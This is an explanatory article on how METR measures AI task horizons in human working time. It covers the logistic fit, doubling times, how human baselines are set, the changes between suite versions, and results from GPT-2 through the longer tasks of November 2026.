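# How task horizons for AI software work compare across coding datasets and with other domains

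## What a task horizon is and how the curve is fitted

A task horizon, or time horizon, measures an AI system's ability in human working time. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because AI systems fail more often as tasks get longer. The best-known horizons are for software work such as fixing bugs, writing programs and training small machine learning models.

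Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, introduced the task horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). It was meant to address two problems with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a percentage score. A score of 60% on one benchmark has no clear relation to 60% on another, and new models reach the top of a benchmark so quickly that it rarely covers more than a few generations of them. Measuring tasks by how long they take people covers a wider range of ability, so one chart can include both GPT-2, which in 2019 managed tasks that take a person about two seconds, and later models that complete tasks that take a person hours.

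The horizon measures how hard a task is. The AI system's own running time plays no part in the calculation, though people often take the horizon to be the time a system can keep working by itself. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its measurements, reports that AI agents are several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because the agents often write code in one go and look fewer things up.

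METR also uses "task" in a narrow sense. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could work on them in parallel. METR wants a long task to consist of connected work, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 50% is also an average over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern makes a second attempt less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would give at least one success 75% of the time. With GPT-5's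 pattern, assuming even odds on the mixed third, the figure is about 58%.

### The success curve

To find a horizon, researchers need a set of tasks with known human times. They run the AI system on each task several times and mark every attempt as a pass or a failure. (Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold based on human performance.) Then they fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

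p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit estimates h, the 50% horizon in the same units as t, and β, the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon, and the rest of the formula turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half whatever the slope.

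For a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, a 30-minute task lies two doublings below the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and p = 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. An eight-hour task lies two doublings above the horizon, so the exponent is +1.2 and p is about 23%. The model should complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and it fails about one in seven tasks even at 15 minutes.

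To find the 80% horizon, we solve the formula for the task length at which predicted success is 80%. Success at 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by the slope gives 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or about 24 minutes. For any slope β, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.386/β). With a steeper β of 1, the same two-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes, and with β = 0.3 it would be under five minutes. That difference would matter far more than the 50% figure to someone who wanted to hand over work without checking it closely.

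A slope of 0.6 is realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.54 and 0.69. Slopes from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) uses a formula for the 80% horizon that is consistent with natural logarithms, and on that scale a β of 0.6 becomes 0.87. Changing the base rescales the slope but leaves the horizons unchanged.

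METR fits the curve for each AI model separately by ordinary logistic regression, which finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and reduces their weight, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get error bars, it randomly resamples families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time. The error bars often run from half the estimated horizon to double it.

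Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that if a model improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve can therefore flatten and the 80% horizon can fall.

The method is a variant of item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. In those tests, the analyst estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right, and ability is measured on a scale with no natural unit. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans, so ability is measured in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard this use of an outside scale as the key idea of METR's chart. The drawback is that the formula treats the step from one minute to two as the same increase in difficulty as the step from four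 hours to eight, which may not hold for AI systems.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend comes from a second, simpler fit. Researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the frontier models, those whose horizon at release exceeded every earlier model's. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the line rises from 15 minutes to four hours in two years, the horizon has grown 16-fold, or doubled four times, so the doubling time is six months.

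Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR does not use release dates to fit the horizons themselves. The success curves would look the same if every model had come out on the same day, so METR found the exponential growth in the data rather than assuming it.

Doubling times are awkward to compare by eye. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
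|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 10-fold |
| 70 days | 5.2 | about 37-fold |

Small differences in doubling time compound. Over two years, a doubling time of 4 months gives 64-fold growth, while 3.6 months gives about 100-fold. The yearly figures are converted from doubling times, which can come from a handful of models released over a short period. A doubling time of 70 days, for example, converts to 37-fold growth per year, but that pace may never have lasted a full year.

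### Where the human times come from

Everything above depends on t, and researchers get it in three quite different ways.

The most expensive way to estimate a task's length is a timed baseline, in which skilled people do the task and someone records how long they take. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and pays bonuses for speed. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half under an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite as relying on an expert's estimate because no usable timings existed.

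Annotated times take less work to collect, because the annotator only reads the task and estimates how long it would take. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, has annotated times. Annotators sorted its tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours.

The third option is a proxy, a quantity that should rise with human time. One example is the price of a freelance job, assuming clients pay more for work that takes longer. For questions about a video, the proxy can be the video's length. Proxies are already in the dataset, but a high price may reflect urgency or rare skills as well as hours, and a long video may contain its answer in the first minute.

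A task's measured length also depends heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use on a task but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A high-context worker, such as the maintainer of a software package, remembers its past bugs and knows where to look in the code. A low-context worker, such as a new hire or a freelancer, has to learn these things first. METR designs its tasks to need little context and times low-context people on them.

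The same researchers measured how large the difference can be on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Maintainers had fixed the issues during their normal work, and outside contractors then tried them. On the four issues with times for both groups, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113, or 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required only adding simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the three AI models METR tried failed it in all of about 30 runs. Across the issues, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

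A horizon in METR's sense is therefore closer to the time a newcomer needs than to the time an experienced colleague needs. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. Four small issues are weak evidence for a general ratio, and the ratio probably shrinks on longer tasks, where learning the codebase takes a smaller share of the time. But contractors are almost certainly slower than maintainers, and this affects comparisons between datasets. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified had in mind an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, who falls between the contractor and the maintainer, so an hour on that benchmark is a different amount of work from an hour on METR's tasks.

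### A horizon belongs to a set of tasks

Nguyen and Fithian formally define a task horizon as the human time t at which an AI model's average success rate equals one half, where the average is taken over the tasks in a fixed distribution that take humans time t. The horizon changes with the distribution even when the model stays the same, so the phrase "GPT-5's horizon" is incomplete unless the distribution is specified.

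When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most such changes to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. The same group made both versions of the suite and used the same method. Horizons differ much more between kinds of work. In its January note, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, and gives poor perception as one reason.

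Such gaps need not affect the doubling time. If every human time in a dataset is three times too long, every horizon is also three times too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. An error that affects only the short tasks is more harmful, because it shifts the horizons of older, weaker models more than those of newer ones and so changes the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that varying the treatment of human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

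Forecasts depend more on how fast the horizon doubles than on its current length. Kwa and colleagues estimate when a model would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, the date would be about seven months later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

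Two datasets agree on level if the same model has roughly the same horizon on both, and on speed if the horizons of the best models double in roughly the same time on both.

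## Software tasks timed with professionals

METR's software series runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 2026. Most of its task lengths come from timing people as they did the work, which makes it the natural reference for the other curves. The series also reflects one organisation's choice of tasks, which METR changed partway through.

### The tasks and the testers

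The suite of March 2025 combined three sets. The shortest tasks are the 66 Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, based on their names. Others are to choose which team should look into an alert, or to fill in a missing word in a line of code. Kwa and colleagues added this set to extend the trend back before 2023, because the models they had started with, from 2023 and 2024, covered too short a period to extrapolate from. The added tasks had to be short because GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. To avoid bias, they wrote the questions before running any model, and then dropped the few that more than one human tester got wrong.

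HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributes 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from one minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, given only examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for graphics processors that speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

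RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning research problems. In one, the tester gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible. People had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours. An AI attempt succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent seven to nine hours.

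For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR's recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, lists pay of $100 an hour plus bonuses. Testers who completed a task earned an extra $50 for every hour it took people on average, and the fastest successful tester earned another $100 per hour. Testers could search the internet and take breaks off the clock, but they could not use language models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to check. RE-Bench testers, however, did have AI tools, which may have raised the score that models had to match. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead.

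METR collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. METR had no usable timing for 21 HCAST tasks, so it estimated their length from informal test runs or similar tasks.

The pay scheme probably caused some of those failures, since a contractor who was stuck did better to guess or give up and move on to a task more likely to earn a bonus. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the success curve to the human testers, they got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid testers for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low. The failures also affect METR's task lengths, because METR averages only successful times, and often fewer than half the attempts at the longest tasks succeeded. The testers who succeed are probably the faster ones, so long tasks may take longer than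 METR estimates. Short tasks may take less time than it estimates, because in a sample of 50 recordings, testers on tasks of five to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Both errors would make AI task horizons appear to grow more slowly than they really do.

### Doubling every seven months

Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, using a simple program, called a scaffold, to run commands and read the results. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. A later version of the paper gives 207 days. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, almost the same rate as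 the 50% horizons.

Models from 2024 onwards improved faster. Using only 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. They found an even shorter one on SWE-bench Verified. At the time, they could not rule out that the faster improvement was noise, since only a handful of models came out in that period.

Of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 ended with the model repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1 a year later. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. The drop in repeated failed actions fits the growth in horizons, because a model that recovers from its mistakes can get through a longer chain of steps.

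### Do parts of the suite differ in level or in speed?

The three sets differ enormously in level, as the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report make clear:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 100% | 54% | 7% |
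| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 (April 2025) | – | 65% | 40% |

Task length accounts for most of this. Speed is harder to compare because no single set covers the whole trend. Models could do almost all of SWAA before they could do any HCAST tasks, and RE-Bench tasks all have the same length, so they can't be used to fit a curve of success against length. There is also a gap between SWAA, which stops at 30 seconds, and HCAST, where most tasks take more than four minutes. Success rates drop sharply across that gap, and the horizons of the early GPT-4 models are uncertain because they lie near its upper edge.

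Kwa and colleagues also fitted the trend without SWAA, using only models released since 2023. The doubling time was 191 days in the first version of the paper, compared with 212 for the full series, and 172 days in the later version, compared with 207. The difference is within the margin of error and may be due to the shorter, later period rather than the type of task.

Performance on RE-Bench may have improved faster than on the other datasets. With a slope of 0.6, a model with o1's 39-minute horizon should pass about 10% of eight-hour tasks, and one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon about 14%. On RE-Bench, o1 scored 7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4%. For o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, the same curve predicts 20%, but o3 scored 40%. So within a few months, RE-Bench went from harder than its task length suggests to easier. I would not draw strong conclusions from seven tasks, but RE-Bench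 becomes important again with Claude Opus 4.6.

The suite can also be divided by how "messy" its tasks are. Kwa and colleagues scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 properties that make real work harder than a tidy test, such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, or no way to check an answer. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

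Messier tasks were harder than their length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by roughly 8%. If we read that as percentage points and again take a slope of 0.6, one extra point lowers a model's success rate about as much as making the task one and a half times as long, and three points about as much as tripling its length. This is a large effect on the level of the horizons, and it matters particularly to anyone who wants to apply METR's horizons to ordinary office work.

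On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This compares success rates rather than doubling times, so it could miss a moderate difference in the speed of progress. The range of messiness is also narrow, and the suite has very few tasks that are both short and messy. Still, the comparison should have shown a difference if AI were improving quickly on tidy tasks and not at all on messy ones.

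A task that is messy for a person may not be messy for a model. In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues changed a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, making the file and folder names meaningless and the question vaguer. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. o1 had done worse on the original version because the question mentioned an "AR report" and o1 searched for exactly those words, while the file had a slightly different name.

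### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025 the suite was running out of hard tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the 228-task suite, for which it added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 old ones and corrected another 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but the switch changed the results only slightly.

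People had been timed successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The old suite had measured times for a larger share of its long tasks, 6 of 14.

METR re-ran 14 of its 33 models. Its doubling times for the two suites, with 95% intervals where it gives them, were:

| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
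| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day doubling time combines old and new estimates, because METR did not re-run models older than GPT-4 and reused their earlier estimates. Both suites point to faster growth in recent years, but the size of the acceleration depends on the new tasks. The enlarged suite lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 models and raised those of the newest ones, which steepens the trend line. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The horizon grows about tenfold a year with a doubling time of 109 days, and about 17-fold with one of 89 days.

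The shortage of timed long tasks matters more for the 2025 acceleration than for the seven-month trend. In its note on the method's limits, METR credits its researcher Tom Cunningham with the point that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks would distort the acceleration in particular. Only the newest models have horizons that depend on those tasks. The seven-month trend covers such a wide range of task lengths, from seconds to hours, that an error at one end has little effect on it.

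### From two hours to more than sixteen

METR added models to the series as companies released them. The table gives 50% horizons on both suites. The last column shows the upper limit of the 95% interval on the 1.1 suite divided by the estimate.

| Model | First METR estimate | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 (95% interval) | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32–106 min) | 1.8 |
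| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min (1.2–3.4 h) | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min (2–8 h) | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2.8–12 h) | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min (5.3–66 h) | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | over 16 h, no precise estimate | – |

Progress between releases was uneven. In November 2025, METR estimated the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, only 25 minutes longer than GPT-5's. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon.

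METR's first figure for Opus 4.6 was even higher, at about 14.5 hours with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to the AI news site Aigazine. METR then found a mistake in its own code. The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every success curve slightly too flat, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR says that removing the penalty in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 row has the corrected value, while the other 1.1 figures date from January, before the correction. The mistake has little effect on doubling times, because a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled six and a half times between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

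RE-Bench had a much larger effect on Opus 4.6's horizon. The 1.1 suite keeps five RE-Bench tasks, all of them public. On four of them, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. When METR left out the suite's 34 public tasks, including these five, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same change moved most other models' horizons by 5 to 10%. Such a jump on public tasks could mean that the model had seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 generally does well on optimisation tasks.

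The result surprised even close followers of the series, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20. By March, with ten months left, Opus 4.6's horizon had already reached half the forecast. Cotra had by then raised the guess to more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long.

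### Why the intervals widen

To find where a success curve crosses 50%, researchers need some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. The suite had very few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually failed. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

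A rough calculation shows how imprecise an estimate from 19 tasks is. If a model could solve exactly half of all tasks of about that length, the share it solved in random sets of 19 would range from about 27% to 73% in 95% of cases. Near the middle of the curve, with a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points. An error of 23 points therefore corresponds to about one and a half doublings, or a factor of nearly three in task length in either direction. The shorter tasks help to estimate the curve, but a model tends to succeed or fail on tasks from the same family together, so the 19 tasks provide less information than 19 independent ones would.

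The uncertainty is also lopsided. Opus 4.6's lower limit is a little less than half the estimate, but its upper limit, 66 hours, is five and a half times the estimate. Opus 4.6 passes most of the many tasks that take one to four hours, which would be hard to reconcile with a horizon of two hours. However, only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. When one of METR's random resamples leaves out some of the hardest tasks, the fitted curve is still above 50% where the data end, so the point where it crosses 50% has to be extrapolated.

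Adding long tasks to the suite made the estimate of Opus 4.5's task horizon more precise. The upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite, which had 14 long tasks, and 2.3 times the estimate with 31. A few weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about as uncertain as Opus 4.5's had been on the old suite.

These intervals exaggerate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every strong model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratios between horizons change less. The horizon grew 12-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, about a year apart, doubling about every three and a half months. Holding the older model's horizon fixed and moving Opus 4.6 from one end of its interval to the other gives doubling times from two to five months. The true range should be narrower, though the last two or three data points are too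 few to establish a precise recent doubling time.

METR stopped giving precise figures with Mythos Preview. It described the model's horizon as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", in a statement that The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted in May 2026. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated and said that METR needed still longer tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

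## METR's longer tasks of November 2026

In April 2026, Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's suite had no tasks hard enough to put an upper limit on the newest models' horizons. METR responded on 20 November with results on a harder set of tasks (Kinniment et al., 2026). Some of these would take a person up to about 200 hours. Others are open-ended, and no program can judge the quality of the answers.

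More tasks of the old lengths would have helped very little. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour, according to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. An attempt is most informative about a horizon when success and failure are equally likely. With the S-shaped success curve, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task right at the horizon, 0.056 for a task with a 94% chance of success and 0.02 at 98%. One task near the horizon therefore gives as much information as four or five of the half-hour tasks, or about 13 of the shortest ones. These ratios understate the difference, because short tasks help to locate a 12-hour horizon only if the curve keeps its assumed shape from a few minutes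 to 12 hours. The post called for METR to add tasks of 16 hours to five days.

### Five-week tasks, mostly untimed

A 200-hour task is five weeks of full-time work. The old suite stopped at about 30 hours, so the new tasks extend the range by 2.7 doublings. METR chose tasks relevant to AI research and development because it wants to know how much AI systems can speed up the development of better ones. Earlier in November, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

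In March, Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks to measure horizons of more than 100 hours. METR did build longer tasks, but its staff mention only three new ones on which people were formally timed. Most of the other lengths are estimates, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, lists among the limits that METR acknowledges.

METR probably timed so few because timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. Thirteen attempts at a 200-hour task would take longer than all the timing for its first suite. At the contractor rates METR advertised for its earlier tasks, a single successful attempt would cost $30,000 (200 hours at $100 an hour plus a bonus of $50 an hour), before any extra payment for speed. METR would want several successes per task to take an average, and on the longest tasks of the first suite people often failed more than half the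 time.

Time estimates for such long tasks are probably less reliable than those for short ones. Someone estimating a five-week project has to imagine the dead ends a real worker would hit, and will likely miss some. An estimator who knows the subject well may also picture a high-context worker, whereas METR's older task lengths come mainly from low-context contractors. Both mistakes would underestimate the lengths of the long tasks, and therefore the newest models' horizons. Allowing too much time for difficulties would have the opposite effect.

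### A doubling time of 3.6 months

Kinniment and colleagues find that the horizon on the old and new tasks combined doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

The original paper's main result was a doubling time of seven months, and figures near four months come from more recent models only. Newsroom America instead gives four months for the original chart, which makes the new figure of about 110 days look like a slight acceleration. The new figure falls between the January suite's 131 days for models released since 2023 and its 89 days for those released since 2024, and the new interval includes both. Results on the longer tasks therefore show no sign that progress slows down once tasks take people days or weeks, and no clear further acceleration.

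The best models now have a 50% horizon of about one working week, according to Faisal, who cites the technology news outlet The Information and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 40-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at METR's new rate. METR's update came about nine months after Opus 4.6, but it covered models that were already out, and the two figures come from different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is too rough to test the doubling time.

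Errors in the estimated task lengths could change the doubling time as well as the horizons themselves. Going from a one-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, or 19 months at the new rate. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the newest models would have reached only 20 hours in those 19 months, and the doubling time would be 4.4 months. If the tasks take twice as long, it would be 3.0 months. Both results are within METR's interval, so a twofold error would matter but would not overturn the trend. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, in which doubling times changed by less than 10%, does not rule out an error that grows with task length. For example, it could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

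METR also offers a naive extrapolation, in which the horizon reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The calculation simply extends the line, so it assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. Working backwards from July, the line stands at about 44 hours in late November 2026, which fits the reported working week. From that starting point, the date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 200 hours |
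|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | over 50-fold | April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | about 5.5-fold | October 2027 |

If today's longest horizon is half as long as METR estimates, the middle date moves to about November 2027. All these dates are far earlier than the first paper's slower trend implied. If horizons doubled every 218 days starting from o1, a model would reach a working month of 167 hours in the second half of 2029, compared with June 2027 on the new trend line.

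The same line gives a task horizon of roughly 60 hours for the end of 2026, which would fall between Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours and March forecast of 100 hours or more. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record in under three months, but on the new trend that pace did not continue. The lengths of the long tasks are too uncertain to score either forecast exactly.

METR may not be able to check its extrapolation with the tasks it has. The longest tasks in the old suite took about 30 hours, and the suite stopped giving reliable figures at about 16 hours, roughly half that length. The new tasks run up to 200 hours, so by the same proportion they would stop giving reliable figures at around 100 hours, which the trend reaches in spring 2027. At the current rate, extending the range from 30 hours to 200 covers only about ten months of progress.

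### Cheaper and costlier tasks

Kinniment and colleagues also split their tasks by cost. Agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, but their horizons on the two groups double at similar rates. The pattern was much the same in METR's first suite, where agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones but improved at similar rates on both.

Comparing two parts of one study avoids a problem with most comparisons between datasets, where different people set the task lengths and different teams run the agents. If agents do worse on costlier tasks but improve at the same rate, the effect is a fixed delay. Suppose agents' success rate near the horizon is ten percentage points lower on costlier tasks. With a slope of 0.6, that gap equals about two thirds of a doubling in task length, so the horizon on costlier tasks would be a little over a third shorter.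 At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given task length two to three months later on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones. That delay hardly matters for forecasting when agents will manage month-long projects.

A real difference in growth rate between the groups would matter more, but this data could easily be too noisy to show it. The interval for the doubling time across all tasks runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months, and each group has fewer tasks. Doubling times of 3 and 4.5 months could look similar here, even though the first gives 16-fold growth over a year and the second only about sixfold.

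### Work that no program can check

Most tasks with a measured horizon are verifiable. An agent fixing a bug, for example, can run tests and try again until they pass. Much of research provides no such feedback, or provides it only months later. Nobody can quickly check whether a team has picked a good research direction. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement, for which people had to set the standard.

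In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) for METR to use in its own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to grade them, and they set a demanding standard. How poor this result is depends on how many proposals from people the same staff would have used.

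A count of useful designs would also not show progress below the threshold. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, for example, both scored close to zero on METR's HCAST tasks, although GPT-3.5 was clearly the better model. METR's ratings of the designs do show progress, from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. None of the designs was useful, so the bar is presumably lower than what METR needs for its own work.

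In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Unlike designing an evaluation, this requires a model to recognise good work without producing any. The skill matters for long projects because an agent that cannot tell a strong idea from a weak one may spend weeks on the weak one. In ordinary coding, failing tests partly make up for poor judgement because the agent can see from them that something is wrong.

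Kinniment and colleagues conclude that agents are improving on judgement tasks but appear to judge worse than experts on tasks without clear, fast feedback. This finding is tentative because METR has only a few such tasks. Making a philosophical argument is also very different from deciding which experiment to run next, and a model could be good at only one of them. The results on evaluation design are closer to the work METR cares about. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told MIT Technology Review that the models' shortfall on open-ended tasks was no surprise, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

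In the week of METR's update, OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The models' poor judgement may partly explain why they do worse on employees' tasks, but those tasks also differ from METR's in other ways, including how much background knowledge they require.

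The judgement results cannot yet be compared with the 3.6-month doubling time, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar cannot be converted into hours. Nobody knows how many such steps separate today's models from an expert, so progress on these tasks could be as fast as on software tasks or much slower. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

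## How far the curves depend on the fit and on the human times

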